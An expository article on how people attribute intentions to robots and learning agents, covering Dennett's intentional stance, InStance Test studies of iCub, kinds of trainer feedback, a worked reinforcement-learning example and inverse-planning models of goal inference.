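# How People Read Intentions into Robots and Learning Agents, and How Wrong Mental Models Damage Their Feedback

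## What does it mean to treat a machine as an agent, and how do people train one?

Human-interactive robot learning is the branch of robotics and machine learning in which a person teaches a robot or software agent while it acts. The trainer may approve or disapprove of what the learner does, show it the task, correct it, or pick the better of two attempts. Trainers don't need to know anything about machine learning, but they still form an idea of what the learner is trying to do, what it knows and how it learns from their teaching, and they fit their feedback to that idea. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied where these ideas come from and how wrong ones affect the learning.

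In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) taught a robot named Nexi to move in relation to an object that the trainer could carry around the room. At intervals Nexi turned left, turned right, rolled forward or stayed put, and the trainer held a remote with one button worth +1 and another worth −1. The robot's program predicted how much reward the trainer would give for each action and chose the action with the highest prediction. Before any feedback, every prediction was zero, so the program picked an action at random and repeated it until the trainer pressed a button.

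Suppose a newcomer with the remote wants Nexi to come to the object. The program randomly picks "forward", and the object happens to be ahead. Thinking that the robot has spotted the object and set off for it, the newcomer presses +1 to mean "yes, go there", but the program stores a positive number for rolling forward. It has no data on the other three actions, and its prediction for "forward" shrinks in unfamiliar situations without ever reaching zero. So it will now rate "forward" best wherever the object is, even behind the robot.

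Knox, the trainer in the real sessions, had designed the learning method and was unlikely to have made that mistake. Even so, nearly all the failed sessions failed because he misunderstood what was happening. Most often, the object had left the range of the tracking cameras, and the program kept using its last recorded position while Knox gave feedback as though the program had the true one. This kept happening until the team added an alarm.

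### Three ways of predicting a chess computer

The newcomer explained Nexi's movement much as people explain each other's. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard account of this habit in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using the example of a chess-playing computer and an opponent who has to guess its next move.

The opponent could take the physical stance and predict what the computer will do from the actual state of its hardware and the laws of nature. This is enough to predict that an unplugged computer will not make a move. In principle, the opponent could also predict a move by tracing the energy through the circuits, but nobody could do this in practice. From the design stance, the opponent assumes that every part works as designed and follows the program's instructions to see which move they produce. From the intentional stance, the opponent ignores the program, credits the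 computer with information (the position, the rules) and goals (checkmate, winning pieces), and asks what the most rational move would be. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent had little choice but to take the intentional stance.

The opponent can do all this without thinking that the computer has a mind. Dennett's definition "does not say that Intentional systems really have beliefs and desires", only that people can explain and predict what the system does by ascribing them to it. Someone can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when reprogramming it and the physical stance when repairing it. Psychologists have tested how readily people take the intentional stance towards robots.

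Dennett expected the intentional stance to work only where there is reason to think a system is well designed for its goals, and a learner at the start of training is about the worst candidate. He also noticed that when a prediction fails, people first revise the information or goals they ascribed to the system, and only later question whether it is rational at all. This order is risky for a trainer, who may see a robot wandering at random and think it has missed the object or is after something else.

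Datteri (2026) argues in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that ascribing beliefs and desires to a robot is separate from assuming that it is rational. In the paper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner turns towards the kitchen after its battery light comes on. One owner thinks it wants to recharge and believes the dock is in the kitchen, and expects it to act sensibly on both, so this owner moves the bin that blocks the dock. Another owner might ascribe the same desire and belief but expect the machine to bungle the job. The two owners therefore predict different behaviour and will treat the machine differently.

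Each owner has a mental model, a working picture of how a system operates, which a person uses to predict what it will do and decide how to treat it. A mental model need not involve minds. For example, a driver has a mental model of what the brake pedal does. Theory of mind, by contrast, is a general ability to understand that another's view of the world can differ from one's own and can be false. In the usual test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the box" fails. But Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* that this child has still taken the intentional stance, because the child explains Sally's behavior by her mental states, even though the child gets those states wrong.

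In Knox's failed sessions, much as in the Sally test, the object had moved and the program still had its old position stored. Any adult passes the Sally test but can still have a poor mental model of a robot, because realising that the robot's information is out of date takes some knowledge of how the robot gets it.

### Learning on four squares

Following a learner through a task small enough to calculate helps show what a trainer's mental model has to get right. The task has four floor squares in a row: a patch of dirt, the starting square, a bare square and the exit. A vase stands directly below the starting square. The run ends when the learner reaches the exit or breaks the vase. The rewards are +0.5 for cleaning the dirt (once only), +1 for reaching the exit and −1 for breaking the vase. They are taken from a larger simulated cleaning task, on an 8 × 8 grid, in *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert,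 Baraka and Broekens, 2026).

The learner's situation, or state, is the square it stands on and whether the dirt is still there. Its actions are moves to a neighbouring square. A policy is a rule, such as "always go right", that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

Rewards that come later count for less. Reinforcement learning, the method of learning from rewards by trial and error, multiplies a reward by a discount rate γ for every step it lies in the future, so that the total from a run is

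r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.95, as in the larger task, "always go right" reaches the exit on its second move and earns 0.95 × 1 = 0.95.

The action value Q(s, a) is the discounted total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the discounted total reward the learner would get on average by following its policy from state s, here 0.95.

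| First move from the starting square | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Left, onto the dirt | 0.5 + 0.95³ ≈ 1.36 | +0.41 |
| Right, towards the exit | 0.95 | 0 |
| Down, onto the vase | −1 | −1.95 |

The best first move leads away from the exit, which an onlooker could easily take for a blunder.

The learner has to estimate these numbers. Hilpert and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard method that updates the estimate for a move each time the learner makes it. In their set-up, each update shifts the estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next move. Suppose all estimates start at zero. The first time the robot steps onto the exit, the estimate for that last step rises to 0.1, while the estimate for the step before it stays at zero. On the next such run, the estimate for the earlier step rises to only 0.0095. Someone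 watching could see two identical runs even though the estimates had changed.

A learner that always took the action with the highest estimate might also never find the dirt. It therefore has to explore, which means taking some actions to gain information rather than because it rates them best. In the larger task, the robot initially moved at random 10% of the time. Observers of exploration can make the opposite mistake to the newcomer's. In many of the remarks that Hilpert and colleagues analysed, observers mistook exploration for aimlessness or for a sign that the robot was not learning at all.

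### What trainers send

In the grid, a programmer fixed the rewards in advance. A human trainer can convey the task in other ways. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) sorts the common ones into evaluations, demonstrations, corrections and rankings. Natural language can serve several of these functions at once.

Evaluative feedback is a signal of approval or disapproval, often just +1 or −1, in response to what the learner did. It is easy to give but carries little information. For example, a −1 for stepping onto a vase doesn't show which move would have been right. Designers differ over how the learner should use the signal. Baraka and colleagues list systems that treat it as a reward to collect, as a quantity to predict, or as something close to an advantage, which measures how much better the action was than the current policy.

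Nexi's program predicted the number and used a discount rate of zero. On the four squares, this rate would give the first step towards the exit a value of zero, because the reward comes one move later. The trainer would therefore have to approve of the step itself. Knox and colleagues accepted this because they assumed that people weigh long-term consequences before they press a button. Trainers may also intend the signal less as a reward than as a message about which action is correct, and psychologists have tested this possibility directly.

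In a demonstration, the trainer performs the task or steers the robot through it, and the learner receives a record of the states and the action taken in each, such as going left from the start, right from the dirt, and so on to the exit. Demonstrations suit complicated tasks, but the trainer has to be able to do the task, and the record covers only the situations that came up.

Corrections start from something the learner has already tried. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change that improves a stretch of behaviour. If the robot went straight to the exit, the trainer might insert the detour to the dirt. This gives the learner more information than a −1 would, if the trainer has correctly identified what went wrong.

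A preference label, the simplest kind of ranking, is a judgement of which of two behaviours is better. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts such comparisons as a form of evaluation. The usual way of learning from them, which Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, set out in order to criticise it, assumes that the trainer adds up the rewards within each clip and tends to choose the larger sum:

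P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(αR₁) / (exp(αR₁) + exp(αR₂))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the discounted sums, and a larger α means a more consistent trainer.

Suppose clip 1 shows the robot going right twice to the exit, for a sum of 0.95, and clip 2 shows it going left to the dirt and back to the start, for a sum of 0.5. With α = 1, the formula gives clip 1 a 61% chance of the label. But clip 2 ends before the robot reaches the exit. If the robot then goes right twice, its total is 1.36, and clip 2 was the better beginning. If it hits the vase instead, its total is 0.5 − 0.95² ≈ −0.40. A sensible trainer has to guess what the robot would do after the clip ends, but the formula doesn't account for that guess.

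### From behaviour to policy

Trainers make the same kind of guess when they use the other channels. The learner does something, the trainer forms a belief about it, the belief shapes the feedback, and the feedback changes the policy, which produces the next behaviour. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) describes teaching as roughly this kind of loop, based on what 34 people said they would do to help two learning robots they watched on video. Nobody in the study taught a robot, so it offers evidence about how people decide to step in but cannot show what effect their feedback would have had.

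The links from behaviour to belief and from belief to feedback need separate evidence. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first link with an observer who thought a learner on a small grid was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward contained nothing about safety. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012) illustrates the second with an everyday example of an adult shouting at a child who is walking towards a dangerous street but has so far done nothing wrong. The adult is reacting to an inferred intention, though the example appeals to common experience and includes no measurements.

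A change in feedback also may not change the policy in the expected direction. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) had 51 people train a program to play Tetris. Trainers who saw a bar graph of the program's uncertainty gave about four times as much feedback as trainers without one. Their programs ended up clearing an average of 645 lines a game, compared with 927 in the control group. With so few trainers, that difference could be due to chance, but the extra feedback produced no visible improvement.

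A trainer can hold three kinds of false belief that matter here. One is about how the agent learns, like the newcomer's belief about Nexi. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) proposes a score for this mismatch. The score compares the robot's actual learning architecture with the teachers' mental model of it, inferred from what they say they want each teaching action to achieve.

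A trainer can be wrong about how capable the agent is. Dandekar and colleagues illustrate this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one well away from it. Someone who expects the car to drive flawlessly after training will prefer the cliff road, and if the car then makes mistakes, it may go over the edge. If the trainer instead underrates a car that can drive perfectly, it would learn to take the longer road unnecessarily.

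A trainer can also be wrong about the dynamics of the agent's world, meaning the rules for how actions change it, including the chance that an action goes wrong. Dandekar and colleagues cite a 2018 paper in which Reddy and others explained poor demonstrations this way. The demonstrators chose actions that would have made sense if the world had worked as they imagined.

The feedback alone may not reveal which of these beliefs is wrong. With the two clips, suppose that the robot is competent and the floor is dry, so clip 2 deserves the label. One trainer chooses clip 1 because she doubts that the robot can get past the vase a second time. Another trusts the robot but thinks that the floor beside the vase is slippery. A third has neither worry, but chooses clip 1 because it ends at the exit and he thinks the label is meant to point out the goal. All three send the learner the same label. Evidence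 of the robot's skill would change the first trainer's mind and a look at the floor would change the second's, but the third would keep choosing clip 1 until somebody explained how the learner uses a label.

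## How readily do people see intentions in robots, and what changes that?

People see intentions in things much simpler than robots. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a shape like a room with a door. As Gordon and Hobbs (2017) recount, they showed it to three groups of undergraduate women at Smith College, 114 in total, and asked the first group only to write down what happened. All but one viewer in that group wrote about living beings, usually people. The other described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms.

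Heider and Simmel told the second group to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, then asked what kind of person each shape was and why the two triangles fought. According to UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, a website that compares the 1944 answers with those of a 2025 class, 97% of the 1944 group described the big triangle as aggressive or a bully, and 75% described the circle as frightened or timid. These viewers largely agreed about the characters, but they had been told to see the shapes as persons, so the first group's answers are better evidence that people see characters unprompted.

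People can explain a robot's behavior in another way, because they know that somebody built and programmed it. They can say that it reached for a cup because it wanted the cup, or because its program moved its arm to the cup's coordinates. Most of the research is about which kind of explanation people prefer.

### The InStance Test

Marchesi and colleagues designed the InStance Test in 2019 to measure this preference. Each of its 34 items shows a sequence of three photographs of iCub, a child-sized humanoid research robot, as it grasps, points, looks at something or moves its head. iCub is alone in 20 items and with one or more people in 13. In the remaining item, a human arm points at an object. The team kept iCub's facial expression the same throughout so that a smile wouldn't suggest a mood.

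Each sequence comes with a mentalistic sentence, which explains the behaviour by what iCub wants, thinks or feels, and a mechanistic sentence, which explains it by how iCub works. In one item Datteri describes, iCub plays cards with a man. In the second photograph, the man looks away and iCub leans towards his cards. In the third, iCub is back where it started. The mentalistic sentence is "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards", and the mechanistic one is "iCub was unbalanced for a moment".

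A slider starts midway between the two sentences, and the person moves it towards the one they find more plausible. The mechanistic end counts as 0 and the mentalistic end as 100. A person's score is the average over all the items.

Marchesi and colleagues gave the test to 106 Italian speakers, 89 of whom had no familiarity with robots. The average score was 40.73, slightly towards the mechanistic side. The team showed that this average was significantly above zero and concluded that people sometimes take the intentional stance towards a robot. But that result is very easy to get, because scores can't go below zero and any move of the slider off the mechanistic end raises the average. The averages for individual items are more informative. They ranged from 10 to 78, and nine of the 34 were above the midpoint.

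The answers of the 89 newcomers to robots clustered at the two ends of the slider, so their average of 41 doesn't mean they were lukewarm about every picture. Someone who chose the mentalistic extreme for 14 items and the mechanistic extreme for the other 20 would also score 41. People also differed from each other, with 27 averaging above 50 and 62 below. Age, gender and education didn't predict which side someone fell on. Neither did two tests of how well people read other humans' mental states, but almost everyone did so well on those tests that they could hardly have revealed a connection.

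### Robots alone and robots in company

Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) shortened the test in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*. They gave a French version of the 34 items to 353 people and dropped two items that participants found confusing. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping questions that people tend to answer alike, and discarded items that fitted no group well. The remaining 12 items formed two groups, one in which iCub interacts with people and one in which it is alone.

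The average score was 50.78 for the scenes with people and 30.62 for the scenes without. A second sample of 135 people had similar averages of 49.19 and 28.35. People who scored high on one group of items tended to score high on the other, but the correlation was moderate (about 0.55), so a single overall score does not show some of the differences between people.

The 2019 paper tested for an effect of this kind and rejected it because the items with people in them did not cluster statistically. But its item averages show a similar gap. The 13 scenes with people average about 50, and the other 21 average about 35.

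Spatola and colleagues suggest that interactions are more complicated than solitary actions, so people fall back on the way they usually make sense of each other. Another possibility is that the scenes with people tell a fuller story, since cheating at cards implies a motive more clearly than looking at a ball does. No scene appears both with and without a person, so the test can't separate the effect of a person's presence from the effect of the story.

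### Do the two stances compete?

A common idea is that people quickly intuit that a robot has a mind, then correct that intuition with their knowledge that it is a machine. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning* (2024) describes this order in the heading "Anthropomorphize first, ask questions later". *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* (2025) likewise contrasts an intuitive tendency to treat robots as if they had minds with people's explicit opinion that they are programmed machines. If the intuition and the opinion conflict, choosing between them should take effort.

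Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues (2021), in *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, looked for that effort in people's pupils, which widen during demanding mental work. The 34 people whose data they analysed watched a real iCub in two sessions. It seemed to be playing solitaire on a laptop and occasionally glancing at videos on a second screen. In one session, it reproduced the varied eye and head movements of a person recorded earlier. In the other, it repeated a single pattern of movement. After each session, participants took half of the InStance Test while a tracker measured one pupil. They heard the test sentences through headphones so that reading wouldn't move their eyes.

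The robot's behaviour made almost no difference to the average score, which was 43.80 after the repeated pattern and 43.44 after the human movements. The team then analysed only 12 people who leaned towards mentalistic sentences and 9 who leaned towards mechanistic ones, and reduced each answer to a choice of one side. In this analysis, people chose mentalistic sentences more often after the human movements and mechanistic ones more often after the repeated pattern. This result deserves less weight than the averages because it leaves out 13 of the 34 participants and ignores how far anyone moved the slider.

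In the mechanistic group, pupils were wider when people chose the sentence that matched the behaviour they had just watched. The mentalistic group showed no reliable difference. A conflict between stances explains only part of this result. It could explain why the nine people in the mechanistic group made extra effort, as their wider pupils suggest, when they chose a mentalistic sentence. But they also made extra effort when they chose a mechanistic sentence after watching machine-like movement, where nothing clashed. The team's explanation is that they were working to fit what they had seen into their answers. Participants also responded faster when their answers were near either end of the slider. Slow answers near the middle could mean that they were torn between two stances or found the picture unclear.

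The team also suggested that the mentalistic group stuck to first impressions because they were less inclined to effortful thinking. But Spatola and colleagues had measured that inclination in a much larger sample of 353 participants and found that people who enjoyed effortful thinking gave more mentalistic answers, though the researchers had initially had reasons to expect fewer. This result counts against the idea that people give mentalistic answers when they don't bother to think.

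### Looks, movement and gaze

The most obvious factor to test is how human a robot looks. Datteri describes a 2017 experiment in which Mandell and others morphed a human face into a robot's in small steps and asked people how much each face looked as if it had a mind. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026) concludes from research of this kind that people systematically ascribe more thoughts, emotions and social traits to a robot when it looks more human. But it also notes that people ascribe intentions and personalities to ordinary computers, which nobody designed to look human.

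A robot's movement can lead people to see intentions in it even when it has no face. In a 2007 study by Terada and others, which Datteri also describes, people watched a motorised wheelchair and then chose which of Dennett's three stances suited it. They preferred the intentional stance when the wheelchair reacted to what was going on, and were less inclined to choose it when the wheelchair moved in a fixed rhythm.

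People can also infer a lot from a small difference in a robot's behavior. In *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues* (2026), 80 people rated five-second videos of a robot driving into a cardboard cube. In some videos the cube moved, and in others the robot stopped as soon as it touched the cube. As intended, viewers gave the robot that moved the cube higher ratings for causing things to happen (67 against 37). But they rated the robot that stopped as more sensitive to its context (59 against 40). A trainer could easily make the same inference about a learner that halts in front of an obstacle, and praise it for noticing something it has no sensor for.

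Repetition might weaken the impression of a mind, since a robot that keeps doing the same thing gives people little to explain. Abubshait and Wykowska (2020), in *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting*, tested this with a gaze-cueing task. The robot iCub sat between two screens, looked the participant in the eye and then turned to one of the screens. Half a second later a letter appeared, and the participant pressed the matching key. Only half the time did the letter appear on the screen iCub had turned to, so its gaze didn't predict where the letter would be. Even so, people in such tasks usually respond faster when the letter appears where the robot or person facing them is looking. The size of this advantage measures how strongly the gaze draws their attention.

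Participants completed half of the InStance Test, did 96, 176 or 256 rounds, and then completed the other half. On the 100-point scale, scores rose by about 6 points in the two shorter conditions and by less than 1 point in the longest. Covid lockdowns had cut the planned sample of 63 to 27, leaving about nine people in each condition. Because individual changes varied by about 12 points, the 5-point gap between conditions could easily be chance. iCub's gaze had a stronger effect on participants as the number of rounds increased. So people may increasingly follow a robot's gaze without becoming more ready to describe the robot in mental terms.

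People's beliefs about what controls a robot also affect how they interpret its gaze. *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* (2025) tested people's reactions to an artificial agent that they believed was controlled by either a human or an AI. When the agent's gaze was ambiguous, people were more likely to think it was trying to communicate if they believed a human controlled it.

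Marchesi, Kompatsiari and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting the Intentional Stance Affects Social Attention*, tested whether sharing an experience with the robot iCub changes how people respond to its gaze. In earlier experiments, people's attention had followed iCub's gaze only if the robot had first made eye contact rather than avoiding their eyes. This time, participants first shared a familiar situation with iCub, which was meant to encourage them to see it as an intentional agent. The preprint, *Adopting the intentional stance interferes with social attention*, reports that their attention then followed the robot's gaze in both cases. The researchers think participants may have come to see even the avoidance of eye contact as deliberate, and therefore as a signal. Because the comparison is with earlier experiments, some other difference between the studies could explain the result.

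*Children Read Intent in Human Eyes but Not in Robots* (Neuroscience News, 2026) describes research in which children took a person's gaze, but not a robot's, as a sign of intent.

### A lecture on how robots work

If people see minds in robots because they don't know how else to explain them, learning how robots work should reduce the tendency. Roselli, Marchesi and colleagues tested this in *The role of prior exposure* (2023) with Italian high-school students aged 18 and 19. They analysed data from 56 students at an art school and 78 at scientific and technical schools.

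The students answered half of the InStance Test and then attended a 45-minute lecture on what robots do and how people use them. At the end they watched two videos of the same scene, in which a person and iCub watch films together. The first showed the scene as the person experienced it. The second showed an experimenter in another room controlling the robot's speech and movements. Roselli and colleagues wanted the videos to make clear that a robot is a machine with no will of its own. The students then answered the other half of the test.

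Their scores went up. The table sets them beside those from the gaze task, converted to the same scale.

| What happened between the two halves of the test | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture, art students | 34.5 | 41.7 | +7.2 |
| Lecture, scientific and technical students | 35.0 | 41.8 | +6.8 |
| 96 rounds of the gaze task | 42.0 | 47.7 | +5.7 |
| 176 rounds of the gaze task | 31.8 | 37.6 | +5.8 |
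| 256 rounds of the gaze task | 39.8 | 40.6 | +0.8 |

When the researchers left out the students from purely scientific schools, the remaining 37 technical students, who knew the most about technology, rose from 39.8 to 53.9. This increase was much larger than the art students', but the difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that the lecture affected the two groups differently.

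Roselli and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is mere exposure, which is people's tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Students who had warmed to robots might have become readier to treat them as fellow agents. The second is that the video taught the students that a human often controls a robot's behaviour, so they attributed the operator's intentions to the robot. To check this, the researchers compared scenes in which iCub interacts with people with scenes in which it is alone. Scores rose for both, which the researchers took as evidence that the presence of a human made no difference.

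That check doesn't rule out the second explanation, because a hidden operator could be controlling iCub whether or not anyone else is in the photograph. A student who had just seen the operator at work could also reasonably decide that iCub was trying to cheat, since the operator might have been.

A third possibility is that the lecture had little effect, and that scores may tend to rise when people take the second half of the test. The study reports no comparison group that took both halves without a lecture. In the gaze experiment, where nobody was learning how robots work, scores rose by almost as much after the two shorter sessions.

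There is little other evidence on prior knowledge. In the original InStance study, the 17 people with some familiarity with robots averaged 36.7 and the rest averaged 41.5, but the difference was not significant. The evidence is too weak to conclude that explaining robots makes people see more intention in them, but it also does not justify assuming that a general talk on robotics will stop a trainer from seeing intentions where there are none.

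### What does a mentalistic answer show?

A person who moves the slider towards "iCub was trying to cheat" may believe that iCub wanted to cheat. But they may instead have favoured that sentence because it was a convenient way to describe the pictures, or because neither sentence fit well and the other seemed worse.

Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, argue that researchers often conflate several questions: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people ascribe to robots when describing them, and whether ascribing those states helps people predict what a robot will do. Someone watching a cartoon can say that Donald Duck is angry with the chipmunks for stealing his popcorn without believing that a drawing has feelings. Thellman and Ziemke cite research from 2008 by Fussell and others to show that people may describe a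 robot in mental terms and then, when asked directly, deny that it has a mind.

A 2012 brain-imaging study by Chaminade and others shows how these questions get mixed up. Participants played rock-paper-scissors against what they thought was a person, a humanoid robot with artificial intelligence or a random number generator. Two brain areas, the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, responded only to the person, and the researchers concluded that participants had not taken the intentional stance towards the robot. Thellman and Ziemke object that the experiment changed what participants believed about their opponent's nature. Changing those beliefs doesn't settle whether participants explained the robot's moves by what it wanted, which people can do without believing it has a mind.

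So the InStance score is poor evidence of what people believe. It is a better measure of how they describe robots, but the choice of sentences causes problems. Datteri discusses an item in which a girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her. Participants can say that iCub understood that she wanted the ball or that it tracked her hand movements. The second option is supposed to be mechanistic, but iCub needs some internal representation of where the hand is to track it, and a representation of the world is close to a belief. Someone who picks this option may still think of iCub as having mental states, just simpler ones.

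Marchesi and colleagues found similar evidence when they checked their own sentences before the study. They asked 14 people with philosophy degrees to rate the sentences, without the pictures, from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale. The team then rewrote 15 of the pairs.

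The sentences may also differ in how well they explain the pictures. In the card game, if "iCub was unbalanced for a moment", it is a coincidence that the robot tipped towards the man's cards just as he looked away. A person with no view about robot minds could choose "cheat" because it explains more of what the photographs show. Spatola and colleagues add that cheating is morally wrong, which may affect people's answers for reasons unrelated to minds. They also concede that putting one kind of explanation at each end of a slider treats the two as opposites. Someone who thinks that iCub wanted to see the cards because its program gave it that goal can only put the slider in the middle.

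Nobody can tell whether a score of 40.73 is high or low without a comparison, such as how people answer the same items about a human being. Marchesi and colleagues tried asking about a human, but participants found it strange to consider mechanical explanations such as motor calibration for a person, and the person in the photographs began to seem robotic to them. A machine without human features wouldn't work either, because many of the sentences refer to things like where iCub is looking. The test is more useful for comparing groups or conditions on the same items, because flaws in the wording affect both sides equally.

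### Does seeing beliefs mean expecting rationality?

When people train a robot, what they expect it to do next matters more than how they describe it. Datteri's main criticism of the InStance Test is that it covers the mental states people ascribe to a robot, but not Dennett's further assumption that the robot will act rationally on them. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning* takes for granted that people who ascribe goals to a machine also assume it is rational, predictable and consistent. The philosopher Stephen Stich had already challenged the idea that the two go together in 1981, arguing that people often act irrationally and we still ascribe beliefs to them. Datteri doesn't take sides on whether Dennett described ordinary psychology correctly, but supports the distinction with examples of people ascribing beliefs without expecting rational behaviour, and of the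 reverse.

An observer can assume rationality without ascribing a mind. Datteri's example is rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson set out in 1991. The analyst specifies a system's goal, its environment and the limits on what it can compute, then works out which behaviour would serve the goal best, without attributing desires to the system. For example, knowing that a thermostat's goal is to keep a room within a range of temperatures is enough to predict what it will do.

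An observer can also attribute beliefs and desires to a robot without assuming that it is rational. For example, someone might explain a robot vacuum cleaner with the rule "if it wants to recharge and believes that the dock is in room X, it turns towards room X", but treat the rule simply as a regularity, much as a driver expects the car to slow down when the brake goes on. This observer and one who assumes rationality will expect the same behaviour while the robot is heading for its dock. But the first observer might also have a rule that the robot spins round and stops under certain conditions, which the second would have no reason to expect. Datteri calls explaining a robot by such rules a mentalistic design stance, and suspects that it comes naturally to people who know that robots are machines, but says that experiments are needed to settle the question.

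A defender of Dennett could reply that we can always make the robot's behaviour rational again by attributing another belief to it. If it turns away from the kitchen, perhaps it believes the dining room has a more powerful dock. Datteri accepts that this move is possible. But because anyone can rationalise any behaviour by inventing enough beliefs, explanations after the fact can't settle the dispute. Predictions are a better test, but they require a definition of rational behaviour, which Dennett explicitly declined to give.

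In 1995, Gergely and others repeatedly showed 12-month-olds a ball that took a curved path from one point to another. For one group, an obstacle stood in the way and the ball went round it. For the other, the obstacle stood behind the ball, so the detour served no purpose. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed the infants a straight path and the old curved one. Infants who had seen the ball avoid the obstacle were more surprised by the curved path, although they had been watching that same movement all along. They seem to have expected the ball to take the shortest available route to its goal.

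Datteri suggests adapting this method to robots. It would cover only one kind of rationality, but trainers often have to judge that kind. A trainer who expects a robot to take sensible routes will look for the reason behind a detour and may infer the wrong reason, while one who expects the robot to make mistakes may dismiss a useful detour as an error.

### Agreeing about the goal and misjudging the senses

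Two people who agree about what a robot wants, and who both expect it to act sensibly, can still make different predictions if they disagree about what it can perceive. Thellman and Ziemke think this may make the intentional stance harder to use with robots than with people. They imagine a busy street with three robots. The first can detect objects behind walls and vehicles, the second can't see through glass, and the third has roughly human senses. To predict what each will do, a pedestrian has to keep track of three different views of the street. Thellman and Ziemke suggest that people start from what they can see themselves and adjust from there. If so, people should predict the third robot's actions more accurately than those of the other two.

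They propose measuring this with false-belief tasks, like the Sally-Anne test for children. A participant watches a robot register where an object is, sees somebody move the object without the robot detecting it, and then predicts where the robot will go. The robot's belief has to be false because otherwise a participant could predict correctly just by knowing where the object was, without thinking about the robot. The task also avoids the question of whether the robot "really" believes anything, because the participant only has to predict a movement.

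Because of the same feature, a correct answer wouldn't prove that someone had taken the intentional stance. An engineer could reason that the program still holds the old coordinates and make the same prediction. Thellman and Ziemke quote Dennett's view that it makes no difference to the calculation whether one calls such things beliefs or "information complexes". The task is therefore a better test of how well people predict robots than of whether they take the intentional stance.

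Experiments of this kind have been rare. In 2013, Sciutti and others found that people watching a robot act look at its apparent goal before it finishes. This shows that they anticipate where the movement is heading, but not whether they can work out what the robot has failed to see. In a 2020 paper that Datteri quotes, Thellman and Ziemke wrote that no research had yet examined whether people can predict a robot's behaviour from assumptions about how it perceives its surroundings. Their own study was one of the first to examine this.

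Knox made a mistake of this kind with Nexi when the tracking cameras lost the object. Being asked where the object was according to the program might have warned him, but a questionnaire about Nexi's intentions would not have.

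## How do people work out what a learning agent wants and knows?

A trainer sees only how a robot moves, and has to infer its goal and what information it has stored. People do this with each other all the time. Suppose a woman walking down the street stops, turns round and runs the other way. An onlooker might think she has changed her mind about where to go, or that she has just posted a letter and is going to her next errand. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from this example and give a mathematical account of how people make such guesses.

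A planner has a goal and works out which actions will reach it efficiently. An observer who knows how a sensible planner behaves can work backwards, asking which goal would have made the observed actions sensible. Baker and colleagues call this inverse planning. It turns Dennett's intentional stance into something one can calculate and test.

### Reasoning backwards from a path

The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

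P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is how likely the observer thought the goal was before anything moved. The term before it is how likely the observed actions would be if that were the goal. The observer multiplies these two terms for every candidate goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

To fill in the middle term, the observer has to assume how reliably the agent picks good actions. Baker and colleagues assume that it chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is higher the less effort the agent needs to reach its goal after that action. The formula for preference labels has the same exponential form, but it describes the trainer's choices. An agent with a large β almost always takes the best action, while one with β = 0 acts at random.

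In the first of three experiments, 16 people watched a small circle move through a maze with three possible goals, A, B and C, and a wall in the way, which sometimes had a gap. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. When the circle went round a wall with a gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its latest moves suited both goals equally. A circle heading for B would have taken the shortcut through the gap. When the circle then turned towards B, people quickly switched to B.

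The team compared these ratings with four versions of the model. In one, the agent has a single fixed goal. In another, its goal can change along the way. In a third, it may stop somewhere on the way to its final goal. In the simplest version, the agent's goal is whatever it has just moved towards, regardless of its earlier moves. The table gives the correlation between each version and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

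| What people judged | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Stop on the way | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal at the moment of the pause (16 people) | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| The goal at an earlier moment, after seeing the whole path (16 people) | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| The route from a new starting point (23 people) | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The best version in each row fits very well, but which version is best varies between rows. Baker and colleagues suggest that people pick the kind of goal that best explains the paths they see. To support this, they calculated which version made the paths in each experiment most probable, without using people's ratings. In all three experiments, that version was also the one that best matched those ratings.

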